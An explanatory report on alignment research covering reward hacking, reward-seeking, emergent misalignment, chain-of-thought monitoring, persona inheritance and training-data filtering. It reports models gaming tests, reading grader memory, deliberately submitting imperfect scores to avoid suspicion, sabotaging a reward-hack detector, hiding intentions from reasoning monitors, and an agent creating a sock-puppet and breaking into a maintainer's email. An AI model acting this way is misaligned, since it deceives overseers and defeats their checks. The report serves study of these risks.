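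*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it grade itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### How often do models game their tests?

Measured rates of cheating range from under 1 per cent to over 70 per cent, depending on what the model can see and whether it can succeed honestly. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 rarely cheated on a large collection of software tasks but often did on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the scoring code on RE-Bench. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already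 computed, and returned that.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for existing programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass counts as gaming the test.

The same tendency appears during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved partway through a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. On tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, these versions often acted to satisfy it at the expense of the task. In one test, the user wanted an odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

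| Model | Tasks | Attempts that gamed the test, per cent | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR's software tasks | 0.7 | Scoring code mostly hidden |
| o3 | RE-Bench | 30 | Scoring code visible |
| GPT-5 | Altered software repairs in ImpossibleBench | 76 | No honest way to pass |
| o3 during training | Tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader | 39 to 42 | No safety training |

These figures can't be averaged into one rate for ordinary use, because three of the four settings made gaming unusually easy or tempting. They suggest that hiding the scoring code helps, although a capable model may find ways around this. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026 and found that the model had put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had detected in any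 public model using the same agent software.

The true rates may be higher than the detected ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a case in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A check that flagged only perfect scores would have missed this.

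### Does cheating on tests lead to other misbehaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also become misaligned more broadly, as MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. One trick was to stop the program early with a signal that means "success", so the tests never ran.

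As the model learned to cheat on the programming tasks, its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tests, in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding harmful aims. When they had it work as a coding agent on the files for their own study, it tried in 12 per cent of attempts to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking.

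MacDiarmid and colleagues think the cause lies in the pretraining text. People who write about cheating often connect it with dishonesty and ill will, so training that reinforces cheating may reinforce those traits too. One of their remedies, inoculation prompting, supports this explanation. They added a line to the training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in over 99 per cent of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, which suggests that it depended on the meaning the model attached to cheating.

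Preventing the cheating also worked, as did using more varied examples in safety training. Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, improved the model's behavior in chats, but the model still misbehaved as an agent. This is worrying for developers because a test made up of similar conversations would have missed the problem.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers chose exploitable environments and described the tricks in advance. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a weaker version of the effect outside a company's production training. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. The method also leaves developers with a model that cheats, which they need to fix before anyone can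 rely on its work.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model could also learn to consider what the grader rewards, a tendency known as reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses short examples to distinguish this from reward hacking. The program that drove its boat in circles hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model that considers faking a test result, then decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. That model behaves as intended, but might stop doing so if the grader were removed.

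Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers want whenever the grader and the developers agree. Telling the model in its instructions that they disagree doesn't work well, because it may recognise that it is being tested. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

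Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model took to be true before testing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a harmless matter of style, such as two ways of building a list in Python, A and B.
2. Use a language model to write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a world in which graders reward A and users prefer B. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
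3. Train one copy of the model on each set, about 20 million tokens per copy. The documents describe only what graders and users like, so the model can't simply imitate an AI system in them.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses A.

The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of A when graders reward it − rate of A when users prefer it

If the first copy uses A in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

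The researchers had to set the two preferences against each other because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must support the law.

Across 14 sets of programming tasks, versions of o3 from later in training sided more strongly with the grader. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

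The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Promises broken, per cent | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
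|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and much less honest when it didn't. A developer who tested only the first case would have concluded that training had improved the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

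The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. On short programming tasks, models trained to please users, graders or leadership each had a gap in favour of the party they were trained to please. Learning to cheat on tests raised the grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 33 to 86 points. Similar training had a much smaller effect on a second model, Kimi K2.5. Reward hacking can therefore lead to reward-seeking, but the size of the effect varies.

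The main uncertainty is how widely the result applies, because the rising trend comes from a single training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published every training stage, and found no such effect. Both results may be right, because Olmo's entire post-training took about nine days, and a model may need far more reinforcement learning, or more initial capability, before it learns to reason about graders. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

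Anthropic's models show signs of the same tendency. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected traces of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. A model can't seek a grader's approval without being aware of the grader, though awareness alone doesn't mean it is seeking approval.

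### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Earlier experiments suggest that training on a wide range of tasks helps skills carry over. This variety may also help reward-seeking spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for how traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

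*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises an earlier model of how training spreads traits. In that model, a reward strengthens both a behaviour and the motivation behind it, and both carry over to other tasks to the extent that the tasks are similar. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can therefore be strengthened by training in every environment, whereas a habit suited to one environment gains little from training elsewhere.

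A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit specific to that environment or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. Each round of training takes place in one environment and makes both that environment's habit and the general strategy twice as common. After 20 rounds in a single environment, the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are split evenly between two environments, each habit doubles 10 times and the general strategy 20 times, so they end up about equally common. With ten environments, each habit doubles only twice, and the general strategy ends up about 260 times as common as each habit.

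*Physics of RL*, which set out the earlier model, found a similar trade-off. Reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was varied enough. The boundary was roughly a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales, so each time the starting probability fell by a given factor, the variety had to grow by a roughly fixed factor to compensate.

Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework against several real training set-ups and models, which supports it as a description of how training pressures change traits. Whether variety produces reward-seeking in the largest training runs remains open, because it depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start and how well it carries over.

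The argument also applies to good traits. Arithmetic, careful reading and a habit of doing what the user wants are all useful in many environments. Variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over doing what the user wants, since both work wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something else. If the grader is wrong in 5 of 100 environments, those 5 favour reward-seeking and the other 95 don't discourage it. Developers who buy thousands of tasks therefore have good reason to look for the faulty ones before training begins.

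### Can developers repair the signals?

Developers can fix many flaws in a feedback signal once they find them, as Cursor did when its coding model asked needless questions to avoid risky edits. A reward for finishing the race would presumably have stopped OpenAI's boat from going in circles.

Changing the kind of comparison can work better than patching each flaw. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The model made up alarming findings when they rewarded it for reporting them. They also tried rewarding it for identifying a behaviour they had planted, and it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

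They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one, and this signal was harder to game. Half of the training cases had no planted behaviour, so the model was no longer rewarded for false alarms. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. Both versions of the task relied on automated judgement, so the improvement came from better design and didn't need people to grade every attempt.

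Some signals are much harder to game than others. Proof checkers leave a model little room to cheat, and so do measurements of a program's speed if the model can't alter the clock or the test. A learned judge is easier to fool because it has to recognise quality in text that the model controls.

Human ratings are near the weak end of this range. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programs. Replacing human ratings with a sound automatic check can therefore reduce gaming. The data-dependence argument is weakest here, because it depends on human feedback keeping a model's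 aims close to what people want.

Improving the grader is less effective when a model already seeks reward. If the model predicts that the improved grader will catch cheating, it stops cheating, and training has no bad behaviour left to correct. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could do well on safety tests for the same reason. Penalising it for writing about the grader could teach it to leave those thoughts out. They recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training, while developers can still change the tasks.

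### How dangerous would a reward-seeking model be?

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares reward-seeking and similar models with schemers, which are models that hide long-term goals. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considers reward-seeking models more likely and, at first, easier to defend against. Each copy of such a model pursues only the reward for its current actions, so the copies have less reason to work together, and it would take little to satisfy many of them. But Redwood expects an enormous risk of losing control once these models are far more capable than people. A reward-seeker that could seize control of its own grading would have a reason to do so.

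Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, warned in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person facing the US military.

Christiano worries that training rewards a high score instead of a real wish to help, and that models are learning to game the grading. His main example, which Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*, is a test of a Claude agent by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. To get the code past the project's maintainer, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

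In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. These numbers are one expert's judgement and depend heavily on his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year, which the experiments on reward hacking can't test. He expects repaired rewards and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

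## Do models inherit human values from human data, and does that last?

Language models pick up human values and faults from human text, but later training can weaken the values. According to one form of the data-dependence argument, a model stays recognisable and broadly decent because its character comes from human writing. This describes a model fairly well after pretraining and light post-training. It is less reliable for a model trained heavily with rewards, and it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from rewards alone.

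### How prediction turns into behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, explains why predicting text would pass on human values. His explanation appears in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton, and at more length in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). If the next letter in a training passage is "a", pretraining makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context, so the network directly acquires a tendency to write what people wrote.

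A base model copies people without wanting anything. If the people in its training text usually answer bad news with sympathy, the model will too. People, by contrast, copy one another only when they want to. In Byrnes's example, a person with no innate social drives sees Ahmed standing in a queue and learns that queueing gets him ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream too. Most people do have social drives, so they also feel some pull to fit in and copy others. They may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, and avoid it if someone they despise does.

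An agent trained only on rewards is more like the onlooker. It can learn a lot about what people want, which helps it cooperate with or manipulate them, but this knowledge gives it no reason to care about them. Byrnes expects such an agent to treat people well only while doing so benefits the agent. He is much less worried about chatbots trained mainly by imitation. When people are kind in ordinary text, they are rarely hiding a plan to betray someone, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either.

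Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99 per cent of what today's models do competently. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult proof. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of producing the proof, a base model 0.1 per cent, and a model trained on verifiable rewards 30 per cent. On these numbers, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and all later training about 8 times.

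Even if those numbers are roughly right, they are weak evidence of whether values last, because a few doublings can change a model's character. If a base model shows a tendency 1 per cent of the time, six doublings would raise that to 64 per cent.

### Which people does a model take after?

Human text depicts generous people, swindlers and fictional murderers, so imitation alone doesn't determine which of them a chatbot will resemble. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to.

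Studies of models' internal activity support this picture. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a network that control character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits through the training of Olmo 3 and found their patterns within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. These early patterns could still be used to steer the finished model. Post-training changed how the model expressed the traits but didn't erase the patterns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the characters a model can play differ most in how closely they resemble the Assistant.

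The inherited traits include harmful ones, such as malice and sycophancy, and can reach the Assistant indirectly. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on third-person stories about human characters that didn't describe how an AI assistant behaves. The characters' traits still appeared in the Assistant, which, according to the paper's subtitle, picks them up from characters it resembles. If so, a novel about a charming secretary who robs an employer might do more harm than one about an obvious villain. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant built from many speakers may have values nobody intended.

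### Does writing about AI shape how AI behaves?

Much of what people have written about AI describes it as dangerous, and a model might learn how an AI assistant behaves from that writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most text about AI removed. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

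The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designs its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Bad choices by the base model, per cent | Questions covered by the extra documents | Other questions |
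|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about bad AI behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about good AI behaviour | 9 | 6 |

Choosing at random would score 50, so the model trained on ordinary text only weakly preferred good behaviour. The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover and lasted through ordinary post-training. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

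The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models behave worse is more mixed. Removing text about AI from the training data helped, but adding examples of bad behaviour had no effect on the second set of questions. After post-training, the model trained on those examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need exposure to bad behaviour before later training can target it. Their multiple-choice questions also measure only which action a small model selects from a list, and a capable agent might act differently when it has something to gain.

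AI models wrote all the extra documents for this comparison. Timing made little difference. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, the post-trained model made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they spread a larger number of examples throughout training. A developer can therefore improve a model's character with a modest amount of machine-written text, without collecting more text from people.

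### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton propose using a learned reward to keep an agent's aims close to what people want, rather than relying on character inherited from human data. A second neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. When the user states a goal, the network chooses and combines measurements that fit it, then adjusts the combination based on how satisfied the user is.

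For a goal such as "improve my fitness", a very simple version would be

reward = a × thousands of steps + b × hours of sleep

Suppose a, the weight on thousands of steps, and b, the weight on hours of sleep, both start at 1. An agent that nags its user into walking 20,000 steps on 5 hours of sleep earns 25, while one that encourages 8,000 steps and 8 hours earns 16. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network raises b to 5. The first plan now earns 45 and the second 48, so the agent switches to recommending the second.

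Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the agent maximises the current reward while the network adjusts that reward to please the user. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of practice. They apply the idea to a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They argue that if the reward were correctable, signs of human concern would change the system's goal before that happened. They accept that this is not guaranteed to work, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

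### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes uses the fitness example to argue that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to increase the hours of sleep, or force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. In the formula above, a million fake steps add 1,000a to the reward, which far outweighs everything else unless a is almost zero, and an a that small gives the agent no reason to encourage walking.

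Adjusting the weights on these measurements helps only if some combination is safe, and Byrnes thinks every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. User satisfaction has the same weakness, because an agent can raise its ratings by deceiving or threatening the person who gives them.

Developers currently handle such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. It would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle to its goals. Such an agent would behave well for as long as people could still correct it.

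Correcting the reward may also fail to correct the agent's aims. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking them would feel good. They are protecting their current aims from their brain's reward system. An agent might similarly protect its current aims when its developers change its reward.

### How strong are the replies to Byrnes?

A better reward network might avoid the sillier failures. Byrnes objects that developers write rewards in code, which can't express what a user means. Silver and Sutton's reward instead comes from a neural network, which could be a language model that doesn't count shaking a fitness tracker as exercise. Human text would then shape the agent's aims through its reward, even if the agent had never trained on any. Byrnes answers that an agent would still cheat a learned reward, but in different ways. Experience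 with learned judges supports him, since they tend to miss a larger share of mistakes when the models they judge are stronger.

One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that the same cheating would limit AI's abilities. An agent that produces fake research papers and broken code is not much use, so companies would have to solve the problem before they could build anything superhuman. Byrnes replied that a company could withhold the reward until it was sure the work had succeeded, for example until the profits were in the bank. That could produce an agent that is very good at making money and still doesn't care about anyone. But the agent would have to learn from rare and long-delayed rewards, which current systems do poorly.

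Another reader questioned whether reward training produces a single-minded agent. Training may instead build up many separate habits and aversions, which is what human values often seem to be. The evidence so far is mixed. Versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training, but an attempt to find the same effect in Olmo 3 failed.

Byrnes's argument mainly concerns a kind of AI that developers have not yet built, which is its most important limit. He expects a new approach to replace language models and learn its behaviour from rewards, without direct imitation. Most of today's capable agents still start from a base model trained on human text. For them he makes the weaker claim that reinforcement learning gradually erodes what they inherited.

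### Does the inheritance survive reinforcement learning?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into lasting decency, decency that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and nonsense. Human feedback removes most of the rudeness and nonsense. But it can't separate lasting decency from the kind that would turn into betrayal, because the two look the same to a rater. Verifiable rewards then favour whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects ruthless behaviour to succeed more often.

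Suppose lasting decency starts out 60 times as common as the treacherous kind, and each round of training makes the treacherous kind 20 per cent more common relative to the lasting kind. The two would be equally common after about 23 rounds. Whether this happens depends largely on how good the graders are. If they catch ruthless attempts often enough that those attempts get less reward on average than honest ones, the same training makes treachery rarer. Byrnes accepts that better training tasks would slow the loss of decency but doubts that they could stop it.

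Nobody has directly tested at scale whether values inherited from human data survive extensive training on verifiable rewards. Tice and colleagues trained their models on example responses and preferences, but not on verifiable rewards. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking, where a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave elsewhere, probably because human text connects cheating with dishonesty. What the model had inherited seems to have survived that training in a harmful form, so a model can keep human concepts but lose the decency that people hoped would come with them.

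### Does written reasoning stay readable and honest?

Models also learn from human data to reason in human language, which lets people check what a model is doing and why. Reinforcement learning can unintentionally change the language they reason in, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to move much further from human language, which they think is "highly unlikely" to be the best medium for thought. They accept that this may make AI harder to interpret.

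Reasoning that is easy to read can still leave out what matters. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o read the reasoning that a stronger model, o3-mini, wrote while working on programming tasks. Monitoring this reasoning could catch far more cheating than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. The researchers then used such a monitor in training, reducing a model's reward when its reasoning revealed cheating. Light training improved the models, but under stronger pressure they learned to hide their intentions, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

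Developers have since applied this kind of pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood estimates that one person could have set up a process to catch it fairly reliably in a couple of weeks.

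The error may not have changed the models much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but thinks these accidents are not the main cause. Anthropic's models don't separate private reasoning sharply from their answers, so training that improves how the answers look may affect the reasoning too.

Google measured how a model's use of shortcuts, or reward hacks, changed when training put this kind of pressure on its written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

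| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61 per cent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26 per cent |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

The problem had grown by about a quarter, but a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the likely cause is the pressure on the reasoning rather than reinforcement learning in general.

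The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so monitoring remained useful. But some models may be able to hide much more. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. A high score doesn't show that a model leaves things out, but it does make reasoning with no sign of a problem less reassuring.

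OpenAI's experience suggests that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model's written reasoning misleading. Redwood Research credits the company with not basing rewards on that reasoning, and observes that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to write down that they intend to misbehave. This gives developers a chance to notice the intent, although it doesn't make the models better behaved.

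### How much human data does good character take?

A model needs enough human text to learn human language, concepts and a range of characters it can draw on. An agent such as AlphaZero, which learns from no human text, inherits no values. Beyond some point, more text seems to matter little for a model's character. The patterns behind Olmo 3's traits appeared after a tiny fraction of its training. Machine-written examples making up 1 per cent of the training text changed behaviour more than removing most human writing about AI did.

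Whether a model's good character lasts depends more on the training developers add after pretraining than on how much human text it learned from. A company could keep all its pretraining text, train the model ten times as much on badly graded tasks, and end up with a less trustworthy model. Another company could use much less human text, choose good examples and reward only honest work, and it would probably get a more trustworthy model. Both models would have needed human data, so needing it doesn't guarantee decent behaviour.

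## Can developers and governments control AI by controlling its data?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. Filtering gives them little control over a system that can look things up or make its own training data, so governments would have to control something else the system needs. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but a regulator who knows how much a company used still doesn't know what the system learned.

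### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch, and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". This caught about 8 per cent of the documents, many of them harmless. The strictest version deleted every flagged document. In another version, a small neural network checked the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and kept those it classified as safe, which cut the share deleted in that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

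The researchers then asked the models factual questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

Filtering matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can train them further. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually disappear within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. However, that is only 0.06 per cent of the amount of text the models were originally trained on, and each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The experiment shows that filtering can stop an attacker with a small budget, but not that it would stop a government.

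The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, prevented models from using the passage. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

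Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Useful abilities did not drop significantly. Choosing a good filter was harder than it looked, because the classifier that did best on machine-written test documents made the results worse when the researchers added it as a second check on real ones.

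A newer method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters knew about as much medicine as unfiltered ones trained with a 7,000th of the computation. The filtered models kept their abilities in related fields. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another approach, which confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can remove it after training.

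Outsiders can't tell how well companies filter the training data for their commercial models. OpenAI said it removed hazardous biological material from an open model's training data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed or how it tested the result.

### Can a model regain what the filter removed?

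A model with a search engine can find anything that is still public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so a model that only repeats the results adds little danger. It adds more danger if it explains the results and helps someone apply them, and filtering its training data doesn't remove its general ability to explain things.

A model may also work out some of the missing knowledge from what it still knows. Developers can filter out documents about a dangerous technique, but removing the ordinary science behind it would make the model much less useful. A capable model might reconstruct a method that follows from general principles, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment that depends on unknown details.

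An AI system would need to run its own experiments to learn the details filtered out of its training data. Biology experiments need a laboratory, so staff and suppliers have a chance to notice them. Hacking needs only a computer, and it relies on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Filtering therefore offers more protection against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

Companies that keep their weights private could benefit from the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the sensitive knowledge, then connecting it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

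Screening training data does not guarantee a well-behaved model either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that Claude, given enough attempts, could write data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

### How regulators count self-made data

A system that writes its own tasks, as Absolute Zero does, gives holders of human data less bargaining power, but it still needs computing power. The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a trigger for regulation, presuming that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the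 model against theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include pretraining, later training and the generation of synthetic data in a model's total training computation. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the total includes the computation used to write all 100.

For a typical language model with P parameters, training on D tokens takes about 6PD operations. Generating D tokens takes about 2PD, because the model only runs forwards. Training also works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about another 4PD.

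Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters learns from 15 trillion tokens of text. It then writes 5 trillion tokens of practice answers, and the developer trains it on the best 1 trillion of those tokens.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10¹¹ × 15 × 10¹² | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing practice answers | 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the best answers | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1 × 10¹² | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
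| Total | | 10.6 × 10²⁴ |

The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. If the discarded answers didn't count, it would be 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below it.

The rules leave several ways to stay under the threshold. The European Commission doesn't count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so publishing the practice answers would lower the total to 0.96 × 10²⁵. It also doesn't count the computation used to train a separate judge to score the answers. Developers' estimates may also be off by up to 30 per cent, so a developer who honestly estimated 0.9 × 10²⁵ in this example would be within the allowed error.

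A small model with 7 billion parameters could generate and train on almost 180 trillion tokens, over half of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public human text, before reaching the threshold. A company that builds on another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In the example above, it could have the model generate and train on about 4.4 trillion more tokens without taking on those duties.

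The threshold was already losing its value as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains that synthetic data, self-play and longer reasoning during use have weakened the link between pretraining computation and ability. It recommends using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of ability. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing the figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must first find out that the model is unusually capable.

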